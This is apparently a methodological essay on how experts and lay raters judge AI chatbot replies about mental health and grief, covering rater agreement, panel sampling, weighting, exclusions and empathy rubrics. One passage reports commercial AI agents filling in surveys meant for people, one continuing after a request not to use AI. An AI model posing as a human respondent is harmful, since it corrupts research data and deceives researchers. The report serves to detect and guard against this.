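Experts' connections to a project can be easy to overlook. One of Bentley and colleagues' six raters had helped write the simulated users, so the researchers left out that person's ratings of how realistic the users were. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

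### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Even well-chosen experts may not share a standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. The replies answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rubric and practising, then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. They scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities.

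| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every figure for a single psychiatrist falls below that line.

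Agreement was especially weak on dangerous material. Jafari and colleagues measured how far each reply's three scores were from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. They call suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement, although replies about hallucinations scored slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and because these are two of the most extreme of the ten categories, a gap between them is more likely to arise by chance.

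The follow-up interviews are the most useful part of the study because each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided active harm. Psychiatrist B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted the AI to say plainly that it was not a professional.

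These outlooks explain the scores on boundaries well. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. A gave a 4 to 170 replies, and C gave 163 of those a 2. A was satisfied if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help, whereas C gave high marks only for an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which on this rubric describes a slightly too directive reply with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist thought the reply fit that description.

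### What the disagreement means

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement can't remove the disagreement. The boundaries scale gives some reason to doubt the claim about measurement. A score of 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis, while a 4 is for replies that clearly state the AI's role and include a referral to professional care. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about the referral, would probably have let A and C report the same facts. They would still have disagreed about whether an AI must give the disclaimer, but readers could have seen that the disagreement was about values.

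Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the researchers describe as worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any reply above another. C gave nearly every reply a 2, so much of the negative figure probably reflects a difference in how high the psychiatrists scored overall.

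C apparently saw the least danger in the replies, although Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw the most. C's scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and in the rubric they printed, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C was strict about boundaries and empathy but relaxed about harm, which suggests firm views on what a reply should contain more than a general distrust of AI. The high scores also matter for the ICC, because if most replies are fairly safe, there is little variation for the psychiatrists to agree about.

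Low agreement also occurs outside psychiatry. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six diabetes specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, rated answers by a chatbot and by clinicians. The single-rater ICC was 0.272 for overall quality and 0.324 for empathy, but only 0.087 for clinical accuracy, where one might expect specialists to agree most. For overall quality, it fell to 0.154 when only the chatbot's answers were compared and 0.045 when only the clinicians' were. Much of the specialists' agreement was probably about which source gave better answers.

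### Why another group of clinicians agreed

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed far more closely. In VERA-MH, one language model plays a user who may be suicidal and talks to a chatbot, and a second language model scores the conversation. Bentley and colleagues tested whether clinicians would score the conversations consistently and found an alpha of 0.77.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
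|---|---|---|
| Items | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of mental health risk | Suicide risk only |
| Scale | Eight qualities, each from 1 to 5 | 30 specific criteria, which place the chatbot in one of four categories on five dimensions |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then a reliability check and feedback after every 30 conversations |
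| Raters | Three psychiatrists, who all rated everything | Six psychologists and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
| Overall alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

VERA-MH's history suggests that the method matters. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier round in which 15 clinicians used a previous version of the rubric after limited training. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. In the later study, pairs disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. Belli and colleagues attributed the early result to the training and to unclear response options. They may be right, but the conversations, the raters and the form had all changed by the second round, so comparing the two rounds can't show how much the training contributed.

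The criteria probably made a large difference. A clinician can check whether a chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, or gave a specific crisis line, without having to define warmth. The conversations also varied more in quality, so clinicians had differences to detect. They put 31% of their ratings in the best category, 34% in the middle one and 24% in the one for serious potential harm, and marked the rest "not relevant".

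The alpha of 0.77 may be less impressive than it looks. It pools the five dimensions, so raters can raise it simply by agreeing that chatbots generally do better on some dimensions than on others. The six clinicians also shared an employer, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given them a common view of risk. In 27.5% of the disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". This can happen because a single serious criterion on the form decides the category for a whole dimension.

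The two studies are compatible because clinicians can apply detailed rules consistently even if psychiatrists who judge broad qualities for themselves may weigh them differently. The high alpha doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would have chosen Spring Health's rules.

Three psychiatrists are enough to show that certification and a shared training session don't guarantee a shared standard, and Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof". Three are too few to show how common each outlook is, or whether C's outlook represents a school of thought or is only C's own. A narrow confidence interval doesn't solve this problem if, like Bentley and colleagues' interval of 0.71 to 0.82, it comes from resampling the conversations. Such an interval indicates how alpha might change with other conversations, but not with other clinicians. How many experts a study needs depends on whether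 the researchers want to generalise about conversations or clinicians.

### Running a pilot

A small pilot can reveal a split of this kind before it affects the whole study.

1. **Rate a shared batch.** Every expert rates the same 30 or so replies, alone. The batch should include replies that plainly endorse the woman's view of her sister, replies that plainly don't, and borderline ones such as "I can see why it felt that way". A few should appear twice. Before starting, each expert writes down what they think a good reply does, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can fit their philosophy to their scores afterwards.

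2. **Check reliability before anyone talks.** Discussion can produce agreement that wasn't there. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* describes psychiatrists assessing British Army officer candidates, who agreed closely on judgements that they had met to make or reconcile. Researchers should calculate agreement for each question separately and also look at each expert's average and spread, which would have exposed C's 332 twos at once. If the study only needs to know whether replies meet a minimum standard, they can test agreement on that. For *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), researchers grouped three experts' five-point ratings into inadequate (1–2) and adequate (3–5) before checking reliability. They should fix the cut-off in advance, because trying several and keeping the best would flatter the result.

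3. **Interview the experts about specific replies.** People can't always explain their own judgements accurately. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first say how they recognised an infection, and researchers found the cues by asking about particular babies. So an interviewer should put a disputed reply in front of the expert and ask what would have to change for it to earn a 4. The researchers can then make that change and have the expert rate the new version among others. If the score doesn't move, the explanation was probably wrong.

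4. **Decide what to do about the disagreement.** The right response depends on what the interviews and edited replies reveal.

If the experts interpreted a question differently from one another, the researchers should revise the rubric. For example, one therapist may have counted "that must have felt deliberate" as endorsement while another counted it as sympathy. A definition with examples can settle how to classify it. The experts should then judge a new batch of responses, since they will remember the old one.

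If one expert disagrees with the rest, the researchers should add more experts to the panel. Suppose four family therapists accept a reply and a fifth rejects it because it doesn't mention the sister's possible reasons. Recruiting more therapists with training similar to the fifth's would show whether the objection is common among therapists with that training.

If the experts read the question the same way and still want different things from the reply, more training may only teach them to conform. The researchers should then report each school of thought separately, with the number of experts in each. For instance, they might report that six of ten family therapists thought the reply should have questioned the woman's conclusion straight away, while four thought that a first reply to someone in grief should offer comfort and leave discussion of the sister for later.

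## Drawing the lay sample

Researchers who need therapists can start from a licensing register, but no such register exists for lay people. Most studies therefore use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to do surveys and other research tasks for money. Whether a panel is good enough depends on the claim. It may show which of two replies to the memorial message people prefer, but still give a poor estimate of how many people would find either reply acceptable.

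### Four ways to find lay raters

A *convenience sample* consists of whichever panel members take the task first. It is quick and fairly cheap. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid Prolific's recommended rate of £9 an hour, or £2.25 a person for a 15-minute task, before platform fees.

A *quota sample* usually comes from the same panels, but the researchers decide in advance how many people to take from each group so that the sample's proportions match the census. The sample then has the right share of women over 60, for example, but they are still women who do online surveys for money.

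A *probability sample* is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses and interviews people online or by telephone. This is slow and expensive, though researchers can save money by recruiting from a survey that someone else has already run. GESIS's *Digital technologies and sampling* describes how the German institute recruited 800 people from a national survey that had selected its participants at random. The institute also recruited 1,768 people through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which could only bring in people who use those sites and click on adverts.

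A *user sample* consists of people who use chatbots. For *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), Inflection AI asked Prolific members which of about twenty things they had done in the past week, and continued only with those who ticked using a chatbot. Respondents didn't know which answer would let them in, so they had little reason to lie. A company can also invite people from inside its own product, but it will miss those who tried the chatbot and gave up, perhaps because of the kind of reply under study.

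| Sample | Cost | Whom it leaves out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Lowest | People who don't do paid online surveys | Panel members prefer one reply to another |
| Quota | Somewhat higher, and slow for small groups | The same people, even though the totals look right | Panel members with the population's mix of ages, sexes and so on judge the reply this way |
| Probability | Highest | People who refuse or whom the list misses | This share of the public finds the reply acceptable |
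| Users | Depends on how rare the users are | Non-users, and often former users | Current users judge the reply this way |

Users and the public are different populations. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, including 61% of those under 30 and 19% of those 65 or over. A sample of users would therefore contain relatively few older people, who are more likely to have experienced a parent's death.

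### Who sits on online panels

Panel members probably know more about AI than the public does. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compares 2024 survey responses from a Prolific sample and a nationally representative sample, which was matched to the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex but more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. The paper concludes that Prolific could not readily replace the nationally representative sample.

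The study's comparison sample also came from online panels, including those of the polling company Ipsos. Both samples may therefore have shared whatever distinguishes people who take surveys from people who don't, and the true gap between Prolific participants and the public could be larger than the study found.

The education gap is avoidable. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, about a thousand in each month of data collection. The sample came within half a percentage point of the national figures for gender, ethnicity, education and age. But a sample can match the country on all four and still contain too many people who talk to chatbots every day. The reply about the memorial may touch someone who has never read a sympathetic chatbot reply but seem formulaic to someone who has read a hundred. Researchers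 should at least ask raters how often they use AI and compare the answers with a probability survey such as Pew's.

### Answers written by machines

Some panel members paste in answers from a chatbot, and some "participants" are software that fills in the whole survey. The two problems differ in size and need different checks.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and looked for pasted answers (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They recorded participants' keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98% for their previous work.

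The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. Across all three versions of the survey on Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged five people out of 150. They could not confirm who had used AI, because someone who writes answers in a separate document would look suspicious, while someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would not.

Their attempts at prevention had mixed results:

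| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | The flagged share on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, which could be chance |
| Asking afterwards whether they had | 38.8% said yes on Mechanical Turk, but nobody did on Prolific, including the five who were flagged |
| Blocking copy and paste | On Mechanical Turk, 29.4% gave useless answers, and at least 27.5% may have used AI anyway |
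| A comprehension question | 67.4% of flagged participants answered correctly, against 90.9% of the others |
| Looking for suspiciously fast answers | Flagged participants were, if anything, slower |

The comprehension result is odd, since all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried could answer the question. Xu and Malkin suspect that people who used AI for the written answers clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. This matters for studies of AI replies, where participants give most answers by clicking on a scale. Flagged participants also gave significantly different answers on six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions, so keeping them in the sample can change a study's findings as well as add noise.

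Software that completes surveys by itself seems to be rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found signs of automation in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences between human respondents were a much bigger problem. Platforms that recruit their own members supplied better answers than those that buy respondents from other companies, and cost the least per usable response.

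Prolific, one of the platforms that would benefit from this finding, funded the study and built its detection tool. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, so the 1% flagged on most platforms might all be people. The tool might also miss an AI agent designed to evade it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that AI could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders cannot test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think that he and others have exaggerated the threat by treating separate risks as one, but one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

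For now, asking participants not to use AI may stop some agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey, 30 times each. Google's Gemini always refused, Anthropic's Claude finished 17 times and Perplexity's agent finished 21 times. When the survey began with a request not to use AI, Claude always refused and Perplexity's agent finished seven times, each time declining to promise that it would not use AI. These agents were mostly honest about themselves, but someone could instruct an agent to lie, and agents have had most of a year to improve since the test.

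Researchers can reduce the risk of participants using AI to answer by choosing the platform carefully, asking participants not to use AI, and including at least one written question, such as why they gave a particular score. Written answers give researchers something to read and let them check for pasted text by recording keystrokes, which they should tell participants they are doing.

### Whether a rater's background changes the verdict

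Matching raters to social media users by age, gender and race barely improved how well the raters read the users' emotions from their posts. Raters' backgrounds could still matter when they judge whether something is harmful or acceptable, and the most detailed evidence on this concerns AI-generated images.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 images that Wang, Díaz and colleagues appear to have used to compare harm to oneself with harm to others. Rastogi's team recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, which combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and 637 people remained after exclusions. Each rater scored about 50 images from 0 to 4, and 20 to 30 people judged each image. At $22.50 each, the 637 raters alone cost more than $14,000.

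The table shows how often a rater from the first group would give a higher score than a rater from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but they are small for any pair of individuals, and the age difference is negligible.

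Raters from the same group didn't agree much more with each other than with everyone else. Reliability was 0.24 overall and between 0.23 and 0.27 within each gender, age band or ethnicity. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the clearest exception, at 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with other people. A rater's background is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will score a particular image, even though it shifts the average score of a large group.

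To see whether this would affect a typical study, Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of other raters would probably pass. The researchers had chosen the collection because opinions differed, so a study of ordinary images would probably find fewer reversals. But if the study is about bias, that 6% may matter most.

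The crowd also differed from trained policy raters, who apply written safety rules. A majority of the policy raters had called 24% of the images unsafe, and they passed many of the biased images that the crowd considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign of blind spots in conventional safety checks. They may be right, but the selection of images made such misses more likely. In the original collection, all five policy raters and the submitter had called 2,308 images unsafe, but only 55 of these went into DIVE. For another 366 of DIVE's images, only the submitter had objected. The researchers also had no information about the policy raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether training or background explains the difference.

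DIVE's raters were less varied in other ways. All had some education beyond school, lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English and had agreed to see harmful content. The "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East because of Prolific's categories.

### Groups that use the scale differently

Two groups with the same average might still mean different things by a 3. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, returned to DIVE to see how closely each group's scores followed the severity of the harm. They tested two abilities:

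- **Ordering:** images that a group scores higher should be more likely to be unsafe. If U = 1 means unsafe and S is the score, then P(U = 1 | S = 3) should be at least P(U = 1 | S = 2), and so on up the scale.
- **Telling apart:** unsafe images should tend to receive higher scores than safe ones.

A group can pass the second test and do poorly on the first. Suppose 10% of the images a group scores 0 are unsafe, as are 40% of those it scores 1, 2 or 3, and 90% of those it scores 4. The group can tell unsafe images from safe ones, but an image it scores 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one it scores 1.

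Both tests need a standard of what is unsafe, and the groups that did worst depended on the standard. When Mishra and colleagues used the trained policy raters' verdicts, the Latinx and East Asian groups did worst at ordering, although they told safe from unsafe about as well as others. When the researchers used the judgement of all the other crowd raters, the Black groups did worst on both tests. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may not see severity as historically marginalised groups do, and that the written rules may cover harms to those groups better.

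They warn against using these measures to exclude groups, and their results support the warning. A low score may mean careless use of the scale or a different view of what is harmful, and the measure can't distinguish the two. Picking the most responsive raters from every group, as they advise, avoids excluding any group but could still favour members who agree with the standard. For the memorial reply, researchers would do better to ask a few raters from each group what a 3 meant to them.

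### Evidence that background matters less

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found very little difference between groups when people chose what advice to give. They wrote 2,262 short dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to a worried team. Each dilemma had two courses of action, one that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and one that opposed it. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between the two.

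Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Americans, English people and everyone else all chose it 42% of the time. Age made slightly more difference. Participants aged 18 to 34 chose it 47% of the time, and the older groups 41% or 42%. The results for assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions were similarly close. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across groups.

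However, these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, and opposite preferences can cancel out. If women favoured empathy towards a sister and firmness towards a boss, and men the reverse, both could average 42%. Each dilemma had only ten participants, too few from each group to check for this. The study also reports no figures for ethnicity, religion or education, though ethnicity made the largest difference in DIVE. Finally, participants chose between actions, and they might have differed more over the wording or tone of a chatbot's reply.

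Age did affect model rankings in the study by Petrova and colleagues, all of whom work for Prolific. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. On average, a model's rank among 28 within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

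Ranks can exaggerate small differences because many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about games, a model that was better at one topic than the other could rank differently in the two groups, even if both would have judged the same conversation alike.

Age hardly mattered for judgments of harmful images but mattered most for which chatbots people preferred, and the pattern for ethnicity was roughly the reverse. Researchers therefore can't rely on a standard list of characteristics. For the memorial reply, a rater's religion, bereavements or quarrels with relatives may affect the verdict more than gender does, and researchers can balance a panel on those only if they ask about them.

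### What weighting can correct

If a group is too small in the sample, researchers can give each of its members more weight. Suppose that 70% of a panel is under 45, and 80% of these younger raters approve of the chatbot's reply to the woman. Only 50% of the older 30% approve. Raw approval is:

0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 50% = 71%

If only 45% of the population is under 45, the weighted figure is:

0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 50% = 63.5%

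Each younger rater now has a weight of 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64 and each older rater a weight of 0.55 / 0.30 = 1.83. Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends more heavily on fewer people. By a standard approximation, 1,000 raters weighted this way give about as much precision as 770 unweighted ones.

Petrova and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method. They modelled how preferences varied with age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted each group's estimate by its share of the census population. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* used similar modelling to turn answers from 1,370 people into national estimates.

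Weighting assumes that the older people on the panel judge the reply as other older people would. Suppose they don't, because 60% of the older panel members use chatbots and only 30% of older people in the population do. If 70% of older users and 20% of older non-users approve of the reply, the panel's older members average 50% approval, as before, but the figure for older people in the population is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 20% = 35%. Total approval in the population would be about 55%, even if the panel's figure for younger people were exactly right.

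The age weights make this part of the problem worse because they give more influence to older people who are unusually fond of chatbots. The researchers didn't ask about chatbot use, so they can't weight for it. Weighting for any characteristic requires recording it in the sample and knowing how common it is in the population. Weighting also can't represent the opinions of people who would never join a panel, unless some panel members happen to share them.

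### What exclusions change

Researchers usually remove participants who seem inattentive. They may include a harmless image that everyone should rate 0, or ask raters to recall a detail, such as who missed a memorial. These checks catch careless raters, but they can also remove people who read slowly, tire easily or are working in a second language. A review of survey fraud by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites warnings that strict exclusions can bias results by removing groups prone to lapses of attention.

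The checks can also miss many of the people they are meant to remove. If Xu and Malkin had excluded everyone who failed their comprehension question, they would have lost 9% of the participants who seemed genuine and kept two thirds of those who seemed to have used AI.

Some exclusion rules affect the result more directly. In DIVE, an automatic filter flagged raters who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, finished in under 20 minutes, or wrote almost no comments. The research team then reviewed each flagged rater by hand. The "not harmful" limit is a reasonable way to catch people who click the same answer throughout, but it would also flag someone who sincerely finds most of the images harmless. Removing such people would raise the average harm score. Rastogi and colleagues left the excluded raters in the published data, so others can check how much the exclusions changed the results.

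If researchers randomly assign raters to read a long or a short reply, then ask a recall question and exclude those who fail it, they will probably exclude more people from the long-reply group. The remaining groups are then no longer comparable. An attention check before anyone sees a reply avoids this.

Researchers should fix their exclusion rules before collecting data, report how many people each rule removed and from which groups, and give the main result with and without the exclusions. Suppose that 63% of 400 raters approve of the reply, and that approval falls to 60% after researchers exclude 60 raters who failed a recall check. Then 80% of the excluded raters must have approved. Random clicking on a yes-or-no question would have given about 50%, so either some of them pressed "yes" every time or they liked the reply more than the other raters did, and their written answers may show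 which.

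## Writing questions that each group can answer

If lay raters and experts understand a question such as "Is it empathetic?" differently, their scores will be hard to interpret, even if the sample is well chosen. Clearer wording can remove the disagreement this causes.

### Twenty-one questions about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compared how consistently experts, crowdworkers and language models answered 21 questions. The researchers took 200 conversations in which one side described a problem and a person offered support, 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own framework, meaning a set of questions and a scale:

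- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has three, on warmth, exploring the person's feelings and communicating an understanding of them.
- Perceived Empathy has nine, mostly on how the reply would make the person feel.
- Lend an Ear, which the researchers introduced themselves, has six on what the supporter did, including bad habits such as dismissing emotions.

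Three experts in communication and three language models answered every question. Between one and 11 crowdworkers had judged each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the 21 values in its results have a median of 0.33.)

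The researchers compared the model and the crowd with the experts' middle score, which is steadier than any one expert's, so the model's 0.60 doesn't mean it did better than the experts.

Agreement varied a great deal from question to question. In this selection, the experts' figure is the middle value of their three pairs.

| What the question asks about | Expert with expert | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
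|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical support, such as advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Trying to explore the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Asking questions that invite the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
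| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Experts agreed most about visible acts. If a supporter asks a question or suggests seeing a doctor, two experts can point to the same sentence. To decide whether a reply communicates an understanding of someone's feelings, they have to work out what the person feels, what the supporter understood and whether the words convey it, and they can disagree at any of these steps.

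That explanation doesn't fit every result. Experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make the person feel understood (0.60) and on how much effort the supporter had made (0.66), although neither is visible in a transcript. Their answers to eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions overlapped so much that the researchers doubted whether the questions measured different things. The experts had probably formed one overall impression and based all eight answers on it. High agreement shows that raters are relying on the same cue, which may not be what the question asks about.

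Experts agreed least on fluency (kappa = 0.28). That item asked both whether the responses were easy to understand and whether the language seemed accurate, so a rater who would say yes to one and no to the other had to choose a single answer. Most responses may also have been fluent, which would lower kappa however the item was worded.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The researchers suspect crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. For example, one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts thought this brushed the problem aside. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the other three took it as validation, as understanding and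 as encouragement to say more.

Some disagreements were only about the scale. The experts and the crowdworker all noticed that a supporter had asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", but the experts called it weak exploration and the crowdworker called it strong. An example of each level might have settled that. But the crowdworkers did poorly even at identifying advice, which is easy to spot, so the wording of the questions can't account for the whole gap. Some crowdworkers may have read less carefully.

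### Does agreeing with experts mean being right?

These kappas may measure training in a framework, and someone can apply a framework faithfully without knowing what comforts people. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third had trained with one of them. That personal connection probably explains little of their agreement, since the median kappa was similar for all three pairs (0.54 to 0.60). Their shared discipline could explain much more.

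Ratings from the people who had received the support partly support the objection. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). The researchers respond that recipients and crowdworkers may both have been generous. This is plausible, because strict raters get a lower weighted kappa with a generous recipient even if they rank the replies in the same order. Comparing the rankings would show how much of the difference is due to strictness.

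Research in medicine raises a similar doubt. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found a correlation of only 0.12 between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinician's empathy. Only the patients' ratings were associated with the patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional wellbeing. However, the clinicians were rating themselves, which is harder than rating a stranger's text, and the patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the reports of how they felt.

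The best answer to the objection comes from a later experiment by some of the same researchers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people comfort a language model that was playing someone in trouble. A language model then scored the conversations on the six Lend an Ear qualities, adding points for the good habits and subtracting them for the bad ones. Another 150 people, with no coaching in the framework, read pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one. They picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten. (A curve fitted to all their choices rises more gently, to 79% at ten points.)

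Untrained people mostly prefer what the framework rewards once the difference is large, so it isn't just a professional taste. But they were onlookers, and nobody in these conversations was really in distress. Evidence about recipients is more mixed. *Say you'll be there*, a study of young adults' friendships, reports that earlier research has linked emotional improvement in recipients to the caring, validating messages that communication scholars recommend, but that much of this research used trained actors.

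In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) found that people can like a message that does little for them. Participants disclosed a stressful event and received a sympathetic reply, a reply offering another way to see the event, or no reply. They rated the sympathetic replies favourably. But among those who had focused on their emotions when disclosing, only the reply offering another view reduced distress. Among those who had already tried to see the event differently, neither reply had an effect. A researcher who wants to know how a reply affects someone has to ask about that separately from whether people like the reply or whether it follows a framework.

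### Who should write the criteria

The choice of who writes the questions matters too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers. The ten lay users had been to a dietitian or had help with their studies. Each participant read a request to an AI, such as one for breakfast advice, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then saw three AI answers and spent about 15 minutes adding to their criteria or revising them. Five language models completed the same two steps.

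Before seeing any answers, experts wrote specific rules from professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted the AI to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A language model generated a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which mostly restated the request. In general, lay users cared most about whether they could follow and use the answer, while the models' criteria focused on whether it covered the prompt's requests.

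People changed their criteria after seeing the answers. The dietitians had no criteria about whether the answer was understandable beforehand, and added an average of 4.2 each afterwards. One dietitian added a rule against diets she considered potentially harmful after an answer recommended them. Lay users also responded to gaps in the answers, for instance by asking for a calorie threshold. The models mostly turned features of the answers into criteria, and sometimes contradicted the experts. For example, one teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next, but a model's criterion required all the steps.

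Szymanski and colleagues couldn't tell how far people were discovering what mattered to them and how far the answers in front of them were shaping their standards. Both probably happened. Few people would think to ban a particular diet until an AI had suggested it, but someone who has just read three neat bulleted lists may start to expect bullets. They propose dividing the work into stages:

1. Experts write detailed criteria from the request alone.
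2. Language models add basic checks that the answer covers the request, and help people turn vague wishes into testable statements. They do this without seeing any answers.
3. Lay users comment on real answers during usability testing, which a developer would probably be doing anyway.
4. If the budget allows, experts return to look slowly for errors and omissions.

Nobody has tested this workflow, and Szymanski and colleagues didn't check whether any group's criteria produce more reliable scores. They used 2024 models with minimal instructions, so current models may write less generic criteria.

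The workflow also gives lay people too small a role for a study of emotional support. Someone asking about cereal can reasonably leave the sugar limit to a dietitian, but a bereaved person may know things about being comforted that a counsellor would miss, such as how irritating it is to be told what you must be feeling. For the memorial reply, researchers should give the woman's message to both grief counsellors and bereaved people and collect their criteria before anyone sees what the chatbot wrote. They should keep that first list, record why anyone later adds to it, and test the additions on replies nobody has seen.

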